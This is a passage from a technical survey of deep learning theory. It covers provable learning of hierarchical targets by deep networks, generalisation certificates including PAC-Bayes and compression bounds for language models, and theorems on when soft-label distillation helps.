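Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, extended this idea to very deep networks. Once a higher layer has learned its part of the target, the lower layers no longer have to account for that part, so their features can become more accurate. The error in the first layer can become arbitrarily small, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only an error at a level set by α. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that very deep networks can learn certain hierarchical tasks in polynomial time, and that kernel methods need more than polynomially many examples to learn the same tasks. The targets are compositions of quadratic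 functions, and the proof needs a highly specialised version of gradient descent.

### Learned features under any input distribution

*A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) compared a trained network with every possible fixed feature map and required the network to succeed on every input distribution. In an earlier comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li proved a guarantee for the network that held for any distribution, but they used particular distributions to prove the lower bound for kernels. Their guaranteed error also depended on α.

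Barzilai counts how many fixed features a class of functions needs. This count, called the dimension complexity of the class, is the smallest p for which some map from inputs to p features turns every function in the class into a linear classifier. Parities over d bits have dimension complexity exponential in d, but ordinary gradient descent can't learn parities either. Comparing fixed features with trained networks therefore requires a class that is hard for fixed features and easier for a trained network.

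In Barzilai's task, each input has m³ bits, divided into m blocks of m² bits. Every block has its own hidden condition, such as "bit 2 is on and bit 5 is off", and the label is +1 if at least one block meets its condition. Earlier results show that any fixed feature map needs at least 2^(cm) features for this class, where c is a positive constant.

The network has one hidden layer, and each neuron's inputs are the bits of one block and their negations. The first stage of training updates the hidden layer once, moving each weight by 1 in the direction that lowers the loss, or leaving it unchanged if its gradient is zero. The second stage uses stochastic gradient descent to train only the output weights, which is a convex problem.

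The first stage works only with added noise. While computing the gradient, the algorithm adds independent Gaussian noise to the bias of every hidden neuron, drawn afresh for each training example, and discards the noise after the step. The noise determines which examples switch a neuron on. Occasionally it leaves a neuron on for just a few examples, all labelled +1, so only these examples affect the neuron's gradient.

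The step turns such a neuron into a counter. It raises the weight of every bit or negation that is on in at least one of the selected examples and leaves the other weights near zero. On a new input, the neuron therefore receives a constant minus the number of active bits and negations that were off in all the selected examples. If all these examples met the block's condition, any bit or negation that violates the condition was off in all of them, so the neuron counts every violation. The output layer combines many such counters into a good approximation of the label.

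These useful neurons are extremely rare, so the network has to be enormous. The bound on the total running time is

exp(C m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))

for some constant C and error ε. Since m^(2/3) eventually grows more slowly than m even with the logarithms, this is smaller than the number of fixed features for large enough m. If we set both constants to 1 and ε to 0.1, m has to reach hundreds of millions. The running time is also more than polynomial in the number of input bits, so the theorem does not make the class efficiently learnable. It answers a question of principle that Feldman and colleagues raised in 2026, namely whether a natural gradient method that succeeds on every input distribution can ever be much faster than the dimension complexity.

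### Learning a hierarchy from its intermediate labels

Daniely (2026) proved in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* that neural networks can learn much deeper targets in polynomial time. Each training example has n labels, each +1 or −1, which describe different properties of the input. For an image, a simple label might record whether a particular pixel is red, a more complex one whether the image contains a curved line, and a still more complex one whether it contains a leaf.

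The labels must form a hierarchy in which first-level labels are simple functions of the input and labels on each later level are simple functions of lower-level labels. A function is simple if it is the sign of a polynomial of degree at most K whose coefficients are not too large and whose value is never close to zero. Any label that depends on at most K lower-level labels qualifies. The algorithm is not given the level of each label.

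Parities show how much the additional labels can help. Suppose the hidden subset contains 50 of 100 bits, and the labels are all 100 bits, the parity of the first two bits in the subset, the parity of the first three, and so on up to the parity of all 50. Each parity depends only on the previous one and a single bit, so the labels form a hierarchy with K = 2. Gradient descent with limited-precision gradients fails on such parities when it receives only the final label, but Daniely's theorem guarantees success with all 149 labels.

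The network is residual. Each block computes

x + W₂σ(W₁x + b),

where σ is a fixed bounded nonlinear operation. W₁ and b keep their random initial values, and only W₂ is trained, starting from zero. The last layer is a fixed orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without changing its length.

Training proceeds one block at a time, with the earlier blocks frozen. While W₂ is zero, a block passes its input on unchanged, so the blocks not yet trained have no effect. The network's output is therefore linear in the one matrix that is changing, and the loss is convex in it. A small penalty on large weights makes the loss strongly convex, so a small gradient guarantees a small optimisation error, as in logistic regression.

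The first block can learn all the first-level labels, because a weighted sum of enough random neurons can approximate any polynomial of fixed degree. But its outputs may not be accurate enough for learning the second level. The second-level labels are simple functions of the true first-level labels, which are exactly +1 or −1. The network might output 0.1 for a label of +1, which has the correct sign, but a polynomial that works on the true labels may give the wrong answer on such weak outputs.

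Additional blocks make the outputs stronger. The proof uses the polynomial

q(z) = 1.5z − 0.5z³,

which moves values between −1 and 1 away from zero. If we start from 0.1 and apply it repeatedly, we get about 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.998. A new block can approximate q, and since training finds nearly the best weights for that block, the loss must fall by at least a fixed percentage. After enough blocks, the outputs are so close to the true labels that the next block can learn the second level. The process then repeats for each level.

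For fixed K, the number of examples, the network size and the running time are all polynomial, but the polynomials are huge. If there are 100 labels, each a product of two simpler ones, the theorem's formulas give about 7,000 blocks per level and well over 10³⁰ examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Daniely expects the bounds to be far from the best possible.

The theorem's main advance is in depth, since earlier results of this kind covered only functions that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute. This theorem applies to any circuit of polynomial size, even one of polynomial depth, provided the output of every gate is a label. Each gate depends on at most two earlier values, so the labels form a hierarchy, and the network learns to compute the whole circuit. It can learn even circuits for pseudorandom functions, because the labels include every intermediate step.

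### A labeller who reveals parts of a circuit

Because nobody would label every gate of a circuit by hand, Daniely asked whether a person who is only partly aware of how they recognise something could still provide a suitable hierarchy.

He models the labeller's brain as a circuit with r layers of d units. Each unit is +1 or −1 and depends on at most K units in the layer below. The learner has to predict a label that depends on K units in the top layer, for example whether an image contains a car. A learner that knew the whole circuit could compute the label without any training, but for one that sees only images and this label, the task may be as hard as breaking a cipher.

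Between these extremes, the labeller also answers questions about wheels, windows, dark areas and whatever else seems relevant. Daniely represents each answer as a majority vote among an odd number k of randomly chosen units in one layer, some of which may be counted with their signs reversed. The labeller chooses these units once, before learning starts.

A single vote gives little information about any one unit. If k is 3 and the units behave like independent coin flips, the vote matches a given member 75% of the time. But adding up many votes that include the same unit can recover its value, because the influence of the other units averages out. Each unit in the next layer is then a simple function of such sums, and so are the votes in that layer. Daniely proved that with enough votes per layer, the labels almost certainly form a hierarchy that the network can learn.

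"Enough" means more than about k²d log N votes per layer, where N is the number of possible inputs. If k = 3, d = 1,000 and the inputs can be any 1,000-bit string, that is over six million votes for a layer of only 1,000 units. The labeller reveals each unit only indirectly, but the labels together contain a lot of information about the circuit.

Daniely suggests that the internet has provided a vast number of labels of this kind, which could help explain the success of large language models. He leaves testing this hypothesis on real data to future work. Real answers are unlikely to be random votes over all parts of a person's reasoning, and some steps may never influence anything the person can report.

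The theorem also requires every example to have all its labels. In practice, a photograph of a dog may be labeled "dog" but not "animal", "fur" or "curved line". Daniely notes that some efficient algorithm can learn hierarchies from one positive label per example, but nobody has proved that gradient descent on a network can.

### Learning a hierarchy from final labels only

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for intermediate labels, but only for random hierarchy models. Cagnetta and colleagues introduced this artificial family of tasks in 2024 to study how deep networks learn data built up from parts.

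A random hierarchy model generates an input from its label. It replaces the label with s symbols, using a rule chosen at random from the m rules for that label. It then replaces each of those symbols in the same way, and so on for L levels in total, each with its own rules. The result is a string of s^L symbols. Ren and colleagues call groups of symbols synonyms if they come from the same symbol. For example, if one rule replaces A with bc and another replaces A with dd, then bc and dd are synonyms. No group of s symbols can come from two different symbols, so someone who knew the rules could work back from the string to the label.

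The learner sees only the final strings and their labels. If m = 4, s = 2 and L = 6, each string has 64 symbols, and generating it takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 replacements with four choices each. Each label therefore has 4⁶³ different strings, far too many to memorise.

If the learner could identify synonyms, it could replace each group of symbols with the symbol above it and shorten the string level by level. Ren and colleagues use the label to identify synonyms. Two synonyms give exactly the same probabilities for each label, because the label affects them only through their common parent. Groups that are not synonyms usually give slightly different probabilities. At the lowest level, the difference is on the order of m^(−L/2), or 1/64 in the example. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 64² = 4,096 observations, so the number of examples grows as m^L.

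The network has one convolutional layer for each level of the hierarchy, and training starts with the layer that reads the input. Each layer applies fixed random features to a group of s symbols and uses ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to predict the label from the first group alone. Its output approximates the label probabilities for that group, so synonyms get almost the same output. The next layer uses these outputs as its symbols. Because the same rules apply everywhere on a level, what the layer learns from the first group also works for all the others.

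Ren and colleagues describe three conditions that make it possible to chain layers in this way:

- The final label must correlate with the lower-level parts, so that a lower layer can learn something before the higher layers have learned anything. Large parities fail this condition.
- The signal must be clean. When a lower layer fits the label on its own, it must not try to account for parts of the target that belong to higher layers. Allen-Zhu and Li's targets violate this condition, which is why their layers have to correct one another.
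- By fitting the label, the layer must also learn features that the next layer can use. Here, different label probabilities for groups that aren't synonyms are enough.

They present the conditions as sufficient, not necessary. For random hierarchy models, the second condition follows from how the strings are generated. Whether the other two hold depends on the rules, since an adversary could choose rules that give different symbols the same label probabilities. Ren and colleagues prove that randomly chosen rules almost certainly avoid this when m, s and the number of symbols all grow slowly with string length.

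Their theorem guarantees that a deep network succeeds with about m^L examples, multiplied by a polynomial in the other quantities. In the example, m^L is 4⁶ = 4,096. With 16 symbols per level, the polynomial contributes a factor of about 49,000, which raises the total to around 200 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Cagnetta and colleagues conjectured that shallow networks need about m^(s^L) examples, which is 4⁶⁴, or roughly 3 × 10³⁸, again ignoring constants. This is vastly more than the bound for deep networks, but it has not been proved and rests on experiments and heuristic arguments.

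### How the proofs depart from ordinary practice

Engineers usually train all the layers together on data whose structure nobody knows exactly. Each theorem changes at least one of these conditions.

| Theorem | Data and target | Architecture | Training procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Smooth target, inputs of length 1 | Very wide ReLU network, with neurons paired so that its initial output is zero | Gradient descent on the hidden layers only, with weights that barely move |
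| Kohler and colleagues | Smooth target | Random connections removed before training | Limits on the learning rates and on the total length of training |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Target is a smaller, smooth network | Two or three layers, much wider than the target | Two-layer case trains the hidden weights only |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, three layers | Simple function plus a weaker function of it | Wide residual network | Both hidden layers trained together |
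| Allen-Zhu and Li, many layers | Composed quadratic functions | Very deep residual network | Highly specialised gradient method |
| Barzilai | Bits in known blocks, each with a hidden condition | One hidden layer of more than polynomial width, divided to match the blocks | One noisy step on the hidden layer, then the output layer alone |
| Daniely | Every example carries all the labels in a hierarchy | Random inner weights stay fixed, as does the orthogonal output layer | One block at a time, with a non-standard loss |
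| Ren and colleagues | Strings from an artificial grammar with suitable rules | Convolutional layers that match the known grouping of symbols | One layer at a time, using only the first group |

Several of these proofs avoid the non-convex problem. In the theorems by Daniely and by Ren and colleagues, every stage of training is convex, and the stages are stacked to make a deep network. In Barzilai's theorem, the hidden layer is trained for only one step, which can be analyzed exactly, and the rest of the training is convex. The theorems by Allen-Zhu and his co-authors come closer to ordinary training, because several layers change at once and affect one another.

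Daniely expects joint training to work better than his own procedure, which trains one block at a time. His procedure uses data for small improvements to a lower layer whose features may already be good enough for the next layer. When all the layers train together, a higher layer can start using those features as soon as they become helpful. But its inputs then keep changing while it learns, so the loss is no longer convex and his proof does not apply.

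## What can be guaranteed about a trained network without a proof of optimality?

The theorems on wide, residual and layerwise-trained networks guarantee, before training, that a given procedure will reach low error on a given kind of task. An engineer who already has a trained network may need only a certificate, which guarantees that this particular network has low error on fresh inputs. A certificate doesn't require analyzing gradient descent, so a non-convex loss is not an obstacle.

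### Testing on held-out examples

Suppose an engineer sets aside 10,000 labelled examples, trains a network on the rest and then counts its mistakes on the 10,000. The held-out examples had no influence on the weights, so the network gets each one wrong with a probability equal to its true error rate, independently of the others. For n such examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives

Pr[|measured error − true error| ≥ t] ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

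The right-hand side is 0.01 when t = √(ln 200/(2n)), which is 0.0163 for n = 10,000. With 99% confidence, the measured and true error differ by at most about 1.6 percentage points. If the network makes 300 mistakes, its true error is at most 4.6%. Using the exact binomial distribution lowers this limit to about 3.4%. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) note in *Bound to Disagree* that the number of mistakes can't give a tighter limit.

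The calculation doesn't depend on the number of weights, the shape of the loss or the choice of optimiser. But the guarantee holds only if fresh inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones and the engineer doesn't use the held-out examples to choose the network. Picking the best of 1,000 networks on the same 10,000 examples raises the margin to 2.5 points, because the guarantee must then hold for all 1,000 at once. Training is a far more extreme case, since it uses the training examples to choose among all possible settings of the weights.

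### Why the size of the network class is not enough

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a network with about 1.6 million weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. If each weight is stored in 16 bits, a guarantee that covers every setting of the weights allows a margin of about 1,350 percentage points between the error on the training images and the error on new ones. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

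Zhang and colleagues showed that a more refined count of the possible networks would not help. They replaced every training label with one of the ten classes chosen at random, and the network still learned to reproduce the labels of all 50,000 training images. Its accuracy on test images was about 10%, the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same architecture reached between 86% and 89% on test images, depending on whether they used standard techniques against overfitting. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95% of the random labels.

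On CIFAR-10, the network trained on true labels and the one trained on random labels have the same architecture, the same number of training examples and no training errors. A bound on test error that depends only on these facts must be the same for both. Since the network trained on random labels has a test error of 90%, that bound must be at least 90%.

A bound can still distinguish the two networks if it depends on properties of the trained weights, such as their size. In practice such bounds on the difference between training and test error are often vacuous because they are far above 1, the largest difference possible. *Generalization Bounds via Distillation* (Hsu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) reports a bound of around 10¹⁵ for a small residual network whose actual difference was about 0.1.

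### The argument against uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter argued in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (2019) that the problem lies in the method of proof. Uniform convergence means that training error and true error are close for every network in some set at once. They found that even with the most favourable set, which contains only the networks that training returns on typical samples, the bound can be vacuous for a learner with almost no true error.

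A simplified version of their example uses a linear classifier. Each input consists of one informative number, equal to 0.07 times the label (+1 or −1), and a million random noise numbers whose squares add up to about 1. The learner multiplies each of 100 training inputs by its label and adds up the results to get its weights. A prediction is correct if the label times the weighted sum, here called the score, is positive:

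- On a fresh input, the informative number contributes 0.49 to the score and the noise only about ±0.01, so the classifier is almost always right.
- On a training input, the weights contain a copy of that input's own noise, which adds about 1. The score is 1.49.
- If we reverse the sign of the noise in a training input, the same copy subtracts 1. The score is −0.51, so the classifier is wrong.

Noise and reversed noise are equally likely, so the training set with its noise reversed is just as typical as the original. Yet this classifier, which makes very few errors on new data, gets every example in the reversed set wrong. A uniform convergence bound must hold for every pairing of a typical sample with a classifier that training might return. That includes this pairing, so the bound must allow a gap of nearly 100 percentage points between error on the sample and error on new data.

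Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy replied in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2020) that one can apply uniform convergence to a simpler surrogate classifier and then compare the learned classifier with it. In the example, the surrogate could keep only the weight on the informative number. Uniform convergence gives a useful bound for a classifier with one weight, and deleting the other million weights changes the score on fresh inputs by only about 0.01.

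Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020), kept the method but required error on the sample to be close to error on new data only for predictors with no error on the sample. This excludes the pairing of the classifier with the reversed sample, because the classifier gets that entire sample wrong. They proved that the weaker requirement explains successful learning in a linear regression problem where the usual one cannot. Both replies make the method work for simple models, but neither gives a useful error bound for a deep network used in practice.

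### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

The margin for 1,000 networks treated them all alike. An engineer can instead assign each possible network h a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data, and allow the guarantee for h to fail with probability δP(h). These probabilities add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

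The margin is small if the engineer gave the network a high prior probability. A compression bound uses the prior 2^(−k), where k is the number of bits needed to describe the network in a code fixed in advance, so ln(1/P(h)) becomes k ln 2. With 10,000 training examples and 99% confidence, the margin is 5.5 points for an 80-bit description, 19 points for 1,000 bits and 74 points for 16,000 bits. The bound uses the training examples themselves, so the engineer doesn't need to set any aside.

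PAC-Bayes bounds extend this from a single network to a probability distribution Q over networks. In the version that Bazinet and colleagues give, the margin on the average error is

√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q departs from the prior P. Suppose P adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each initial weight and Q adds the same noise to each trained weight. If training moved the weights by a distance D, then KL = D²/(2σ²). For D = 10, σ = 0.1 and 50,000 examples, the margin is 22 points at 99% confidence. If the network still fits the data with twice as much noise, the margin falls to 11 points. The number of weights does not appear directly, so a huge network can have a good bound if it tolerates noise.

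In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy searched for a distribution Q that minimised the bound. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), this gave a non-vacuous bound for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. But the guarantee applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random from Q, not to one with fixed weights.

### The newest bounds for language models

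Large language models have billions of weights, so researchers need very short descriptions of them. One way to shorten the description is to start from an existing model and describe only what fine-tuning changed. The original model then adds nothing to the description's length, provided it was chosen independently of the examples used for the bound.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies error rates for models that judge whether another model's answer is safe. In the smallest version for a model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuning adjusts one number in each of 32 layers. Storing these numbers at 2 bits each, plus a shared 16-bit scale, takes 80 bits. On a dataset of about 300,000 examples, this family of methods gave certified error rates between 16.9% and 22.6% for five models, with 95% confidence.

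LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, needed between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on the same data. Even at 0.8 million bits, the simple compression formula gives a margin of 96 points, and every LoRA certificate in the paper was vacuous. Yet the LoRA models had test errors 2.1 to 6.7 points lower than the compact models, which had the better certificates.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) obtained lower bounds on the accuracy of a model with 4 billion weights after reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. They trained a teacher with a large adapter (a set of added weights, few compared with the model's own), then distilled it into a student with a tiny one. In four areas, including mathematics and programming, the student's guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above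 the original model's measured accuracy and within 6–11% of the student's own.

For models trained from scratch, the description has to cover everything the model learned. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes the training process instead of the final weights. A student model generates text samples, and a teacher selects which of them the student trains on. Anyone who knows the student's starting weights and random seed needs only the list of selections to repeat the training. The closer the student already is to the teacher, the fewer bits each selection takes.

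With this method, a language model trained on 20 tokens (word pieces) per weight needs roughly 1 bit per weight. The margin in their bound is

C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C,

where C is essentially the description length per training token multiplied by ln 2, V is the number of different tokens and Σ reflects how much the loss varies. With 50,000 different tokens, 1 bit per weight gives 0.64 plus 0.19Σ, measured in nats of loss per token. At 4 bits per weight, the level that earlier bounds relied on, the result is 2.0 plus 0.37Σ. Qiu and colleagues found that the bits per weight fall as models grow, so the margin shrinks with scale. The guarantee applies to the student and not to the teacher, and it concerns a slightly smoothed version of the student's predictions.

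A non-vacuous bound can be only slightly better than random guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.62 bits for random guessing. The bound is equivalent to guessing among 29,000 equally likely tokens instead of 50,000, while the model's measured loss of 7.37 bits corresponds to about 165. Many bounds also cover only a compressed copy of the model. An earlier bound for LLaMA2, for example, holds for a version with 2-bit weights and not for the original.

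### Bounding a network through its distillation

Hsu and colleagues used distillation to carry a guarantee back to the original network. Let f be the original, g a simpler network distilled from it, and p_f and p_g the probabilities they assign to the correct class. Whenever f makes a mistake, p_f is at most ½, so

1 ≤ 2(1 − p_f) ≤ 2(1 − p_g) + 2|p_f − p_g|.

Averaging over fresh inputs shows that the error of f is at most twice the average of 1 − p_g, plus twice the average difference between the two networks' outputs. The first average depends only on g, so g's simplicity is enough to bound it.

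The second also involves the complicated network f, but it can be bounded using the networks' full outputs, without labels. Hsu and colleagues therefore estimate it on many artificial inputs. This works if the artificial inputs cover the region where real ones occur. When the density of real inputs is smooth, they ensure this by drawing half of the artificial inputs uniformly at random and making the rest by adding Gaussian noise to training inputs.

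The recipe is impractical for images because the noise would obscure the picture. The standard deviation of the noise is n^(−1/(2α+d)), where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of input values and α, at most 1, measures smoothness. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, which gives a standard deviation of at least 0.996 for pixel values between 0 and 1.

In the experiments, distillation reduced the bound from 10¹⁵ to about 100,000, which is still vacuous, while hardly changing the outputs. But the distance between the original and distilled networks was 0.003 with true labels and 0.012 with fully random ones, which suggests that the network trained on true labels was simpler.

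Bazinet and colleagues point out that this bound also contains constants nobody can compute, and propose a version without them. If f is wrong on an input, either the surrogate g is wrong too or the two disagree. The error of f is therefore at most the error of g plus the rate at which they disagree. An engineer can measure the disagreement rate on unlabelled inputs that neither network was trained on. Bazinet and colleagues applied their bound to ordinary image classifiers, using several kinds of surrogate, and compared the results with two bounds that don't need a surrogate. All the bounds hold with 99% confidence.

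| Upper limit on the original network's error (%) | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured test error, for comparison | 0.50 | 5.84 |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset, tested on the rest | 1.79 | 17.36 |
| Compressed surrogate | 3.45 | 35.06 |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.83 | 28.13 |
| No surrogate, based on a partition of the inputs | 86.55 | 90.58 |
| No surrogate, based on the size of the weights | 3.14 × 10⁸ | 3.80 × 10²¹ |

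The best surrogate is the one certified by held-out examples. In this experiment the unlabelled inputs also came from a labelled dataset, and testing the CIFAR-10 network directly on those 9,000 or so images would have given a limit of about 7.5%. Testing the network indirectly, through a surrogate, is worthwhile only when labels are scarce and unlabelled inputs are plentiful.

### Certificates do not predict training

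A certificate adds a margin to an error measured after training. Lamb and colleagues make no assumptions about the learning algorithm, and Zhu and colleagues note that their bound allows any procedure for choosing the model. This generality is also why certificates cannot explain learning. Generalisation bounds do not reduce the optimisation error. For example, if a network fails to learn a parity over 50 of 100 bits and gets half of 10,000 held-out examples wrong, the certificate correctly places its true error between 48.4% and 51.6%.

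Certificates can still compare two students that have already been trained. Suppose a student trained on soft labels makes errors on 5% of 10,000 held-out examples, and one trained on hard labels makes errors on 9%. With 99% confidence, both measured error rates are within 1.8 percentage points of the true rates, so the first student is better. This comparison doesn't establish that soft labels would produce the better student from other random initial weights or on another task. Showing that distillation helps in general would require a guarantee about the training process.

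### Predicting average behaviour instead

Simon and colleagues propose replacing the search for worst-case guarantees with "learning mechanics", a theory that would accurately predict how networks typically behave and be checked by experiment, as in physics. They think classical learning theory asks good questions about why training finds a function that generalises and why gradient methods suffice. But they expect the answers to depend on specific properties of deep learning and natural data, so a theorem that covers all data would miss them.

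Their examples include a rule for choosing the learning rate. With the usual scaling of a network's weights, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider. Theorists studied infinitely wide networks and found a different scaling under which the best rate stays nearly constant. Engineers can therefore tune the rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one. This saves a lot of computation, although the theory does not fully explain why it works so well at realistic widths, and nobody has proved that it must.

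Simon and colleagues answer several objections to their programme:

- Researchers have looked for such a theory for decades without success. They reply that large networks are recent, that these provide many new regularities to measure, and that other sciences also took decades.
- Existing theory covers models far simpler than a language model. They agree that a full account will take a long time, but point to partial theories that engineers already use, such as the learning-rate rule.
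- The real need is for a theory of data. They think both are necessary, because a theory also has to explain how a network learns the structure in the data.
- AI systems will work out the theory first. They doubt that AI will do so alone, and argue that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand.

They also acknowledge gaps. For example, the loss of large models falls as a power of their size and training data, but no theory can reliably predict the exponents in advance. They expect learning mechanics to break down for small or specially constructed networks, which provide much of the evidence on spurious minima and parities.

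Predictions of average behavior may well be more useful to engineers than the theorems proved so far, whose bounds often require impractically many examples. For instance, a theory that predicted what share of training runs get stuck at a spurious minimum would help engineers decide how many runs to start, while a proof that some run can get stuck would not.

A worst-case guarantee rules out failures that a low average error allows. A network with a predicted average error of 1% over 1,000 tasks can still fail completely on ten of them, but not if a theorem guarantees an error of at most 1% on every task in the family. This matters most when someone is looking for failures, as an attacker does with a safety filter. A theorem also comes with stated conditions and a known probability of failure, while a prediction that has held for past networks has an unknown probability of failing on the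 next one.

To prove that a student trained on soft labels does better than one trained on hard labels, we still need bounds on both students' losses. A theory of average behaviour would give us those bounds only if we could also bound the error of its predictions.

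## What do the proofs that distillation helps assume?

Several theorems show a benefit from soft labels, although nobody can bound the losses of two deep students in general. The proofs deal with non-convex training in different ways. Some assume that training succeeds, some study a student simple enough to solve exactly, and others bound a quantity that doesn't depend on how well training went. One proof analyzes gradient descent on a non-linear network, but only for artificial data.

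### Assumed rates of learning

Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, explained distillation in terms of how fast the error falls as the number of training examples, n, grows. In classical theory, a classifier's excess error shrinks roughly as 1/n if some model in its class fits the data perfectly, and as 1/√n otherwise. Ignoring constants, reaching an excess error of 0.001 takes 1,000 examples at the fast rate and a million at the slow one.

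Let C_s and C_t be the capacities of the student and the teacher, which measure how flexible each class of models is. Lopez-Paz and colleagues assume three bounds:

- If the student trains on labels, its loss exceeds that of the true function by at most C_s/√n + ε_s.
- If the teacher trains on labels, its loss exceeds that of the true function by at most C_t/n + ε_t.
- If the student trains on the teacher's outputs alone, its loss exceeds the teacher's by at most C_s/n^α + ε_l, where α is between ½ and 1.

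Each ε is an approximation error. Adding the last two bounds limits the distilled student's excess loss over the true function, so distillation has the better guarantee if

C_s/n^α + C_t/n + ε_l + ε_t ≤ C_s/√n + ε_s.

Suppose there are 10,000 examples, both capacities are 20, and the approximation errors total 0.05 on each side. The right-hand side is then 0.25. With α = ¾, the left-hand side is 0.02 + 0.002 + 0.05 = 0.072, so distillation has a clear advantage. With α = ½, the left-hand side rises to 0.252, which is slightly more than the right-hand side, so the advantage disappears.

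The outcome therefore depends on α. Lopez-Paz and colleagues believe, but do not prove, that α usually exceeds ½, because a soft label contains a real number for every class while a hard label only names one. α can't exceed ½ in every case, because Boix-Adserà constructs problems in which even a learner with full access to the teacher must distinguish slightly different input distributions, which takes as many examples as the slow rate implies.

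They also suggest that distillation can do better because ε_s is much larger than ε_l + ε_t. But ε_s is the smallest excess loss that any student of this architecture can have, whatever labels it trains on, so distillation can't reduce the excess loss below that. The teacher's capacity is another difficulty, because the teacher is usually a large network and the student a small one. If C_t is a million in the example, the teacher's term alone is 100 and the bound is useless.

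Even if the inequality holds, it compares two upper bounds. The student trained on labels might do far better than 0.25.

The proof also assumes that training succeeds. Lopez-Paz and colleagues define the teacher as the model in its class with the lowest regularised training loss, and the student as the model in its class with the lowest distillation loss. This sets the optimisation error to zero, so nobody knows whether a deep student trained in practice attains the assumed rates.

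### A linear student that recovers its teacher

Phuong and Lampert proved more by assuming less about training but much more about the models. Their teacher computes a weighted sum w*·x of d inputs and outputs the probability σ(w*·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The student has the same form. If its weights start at zero and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, the student recovers the teacher's weights exactly from n ≥ d soft labels, with probability one if the inputs are drawn from a distribution with a density.

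Take a teacher with weights (2, −1) and two training inputs, (1, 0) and (1, 1). The weighted sums are 2 and 1, so the soft labels are about 0.88 and 0.73. Since σ is invertible, a student with weights (w₁, w₂) that matches both labels must satisfy

w₁ = 2 and w₁ + w₂ = 1.

The only solution is (2, −1), the teacher's own weights.

The hard labels are 1 for both inputs, which requires only that w₁ and w₁ + w₂ be positive. The teacher's weights (2, −1) fit these labels, but so do (1, 1) and infinitely many others. Gradient descent from zero doesn't reach the teacher's weights, because the input (1, 0) has no effect on w₂ and (1, 1) always increases it, so w₂ becomes positive and stays positive. The weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches (1, 0), which is 26.6° from the teacher's. A student with that direction disagrees with the teacher on about 15% of new inputs if they are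 spread evenly in all directions.

With fewer soft labels than dimensions, many students match all the labels. Gradient descent changes the weights only within the span of the training inputs, so a student that starts at zero ends at the projection of w* onto that span. A student trained only on the soft label for (1, 1) learns the weights (0.5, 0.5), which are 71.6° from the teacher's. Phuong and Lampert proved that adding a training input never increases this angle, although it can with hard labels.

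They then bounded how often the student disagrees with the teacher. Suppose every input lies within 60° of the line through the teacher's weight vector, and half of them lie within 30°. If even one training input lies within 30° of the line, the student's weight vector is within 30° of the teacher's. A new input on the teacher's side is then less than 90° from both weight vectors, and one on the opposite side is less than 90° from both of their opposites, so the student and teacher give it the same class. They can disagree only if all n training inputs lie more than 30° from the line, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. With ten examples, the expected disagreement is therefore at most about 0.1%, even if the input has 1,000 dimensions.

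Such a favourable distribution is unusual in high dimensions. If the inputs are standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, nearly all are within 5° of perpendicular to the teacher's weights. In experiments with 20 examples in 1,000 dimensions, Phuong and Lampert found that the student agreed with the teacher more often when more of the inputs were aligned with the teacher's weights.

When examples are scarce, the guarantee relies on gradient descent reaching one particular minimum, because low training loss alone doesn't explain the result. Phuong and Lampert trained a student on 100 soft-labelled images of the digits 0 and 1, each with 784 pixels. When they then shifted its weights in directions perpendicular to all the training inputs, the training loss stayed the same, but the student generally disagreed with the teacher more often.

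This proof relies on convexity to supply the missing guarantee on training, as do the theorems by Xie and colleagues. The target is also as favourable as possible, because the student can represent the teacher exactly. Phuong and Lampert measure the student's agreement with the teacher, so a student that recovers the weights of a bad teacher counts as a success.

### What a deep linear student adds

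Phuong and Lampert extended the theorem to deep linear students, whose weights are products of several matrices. The student still computes a linear function, but its loss is no longer convex and has a saddle at the origin. They proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps recovers the teacher exactly from n ≥ d soft labels, and comes as close as desired to the projection from fewer, under three conditions on the initial weights:

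- They are small enough.
- They give a lower loss than all-zero weights.
- Adjacent layers are balanced, which for single weights a and b means that a² = b².

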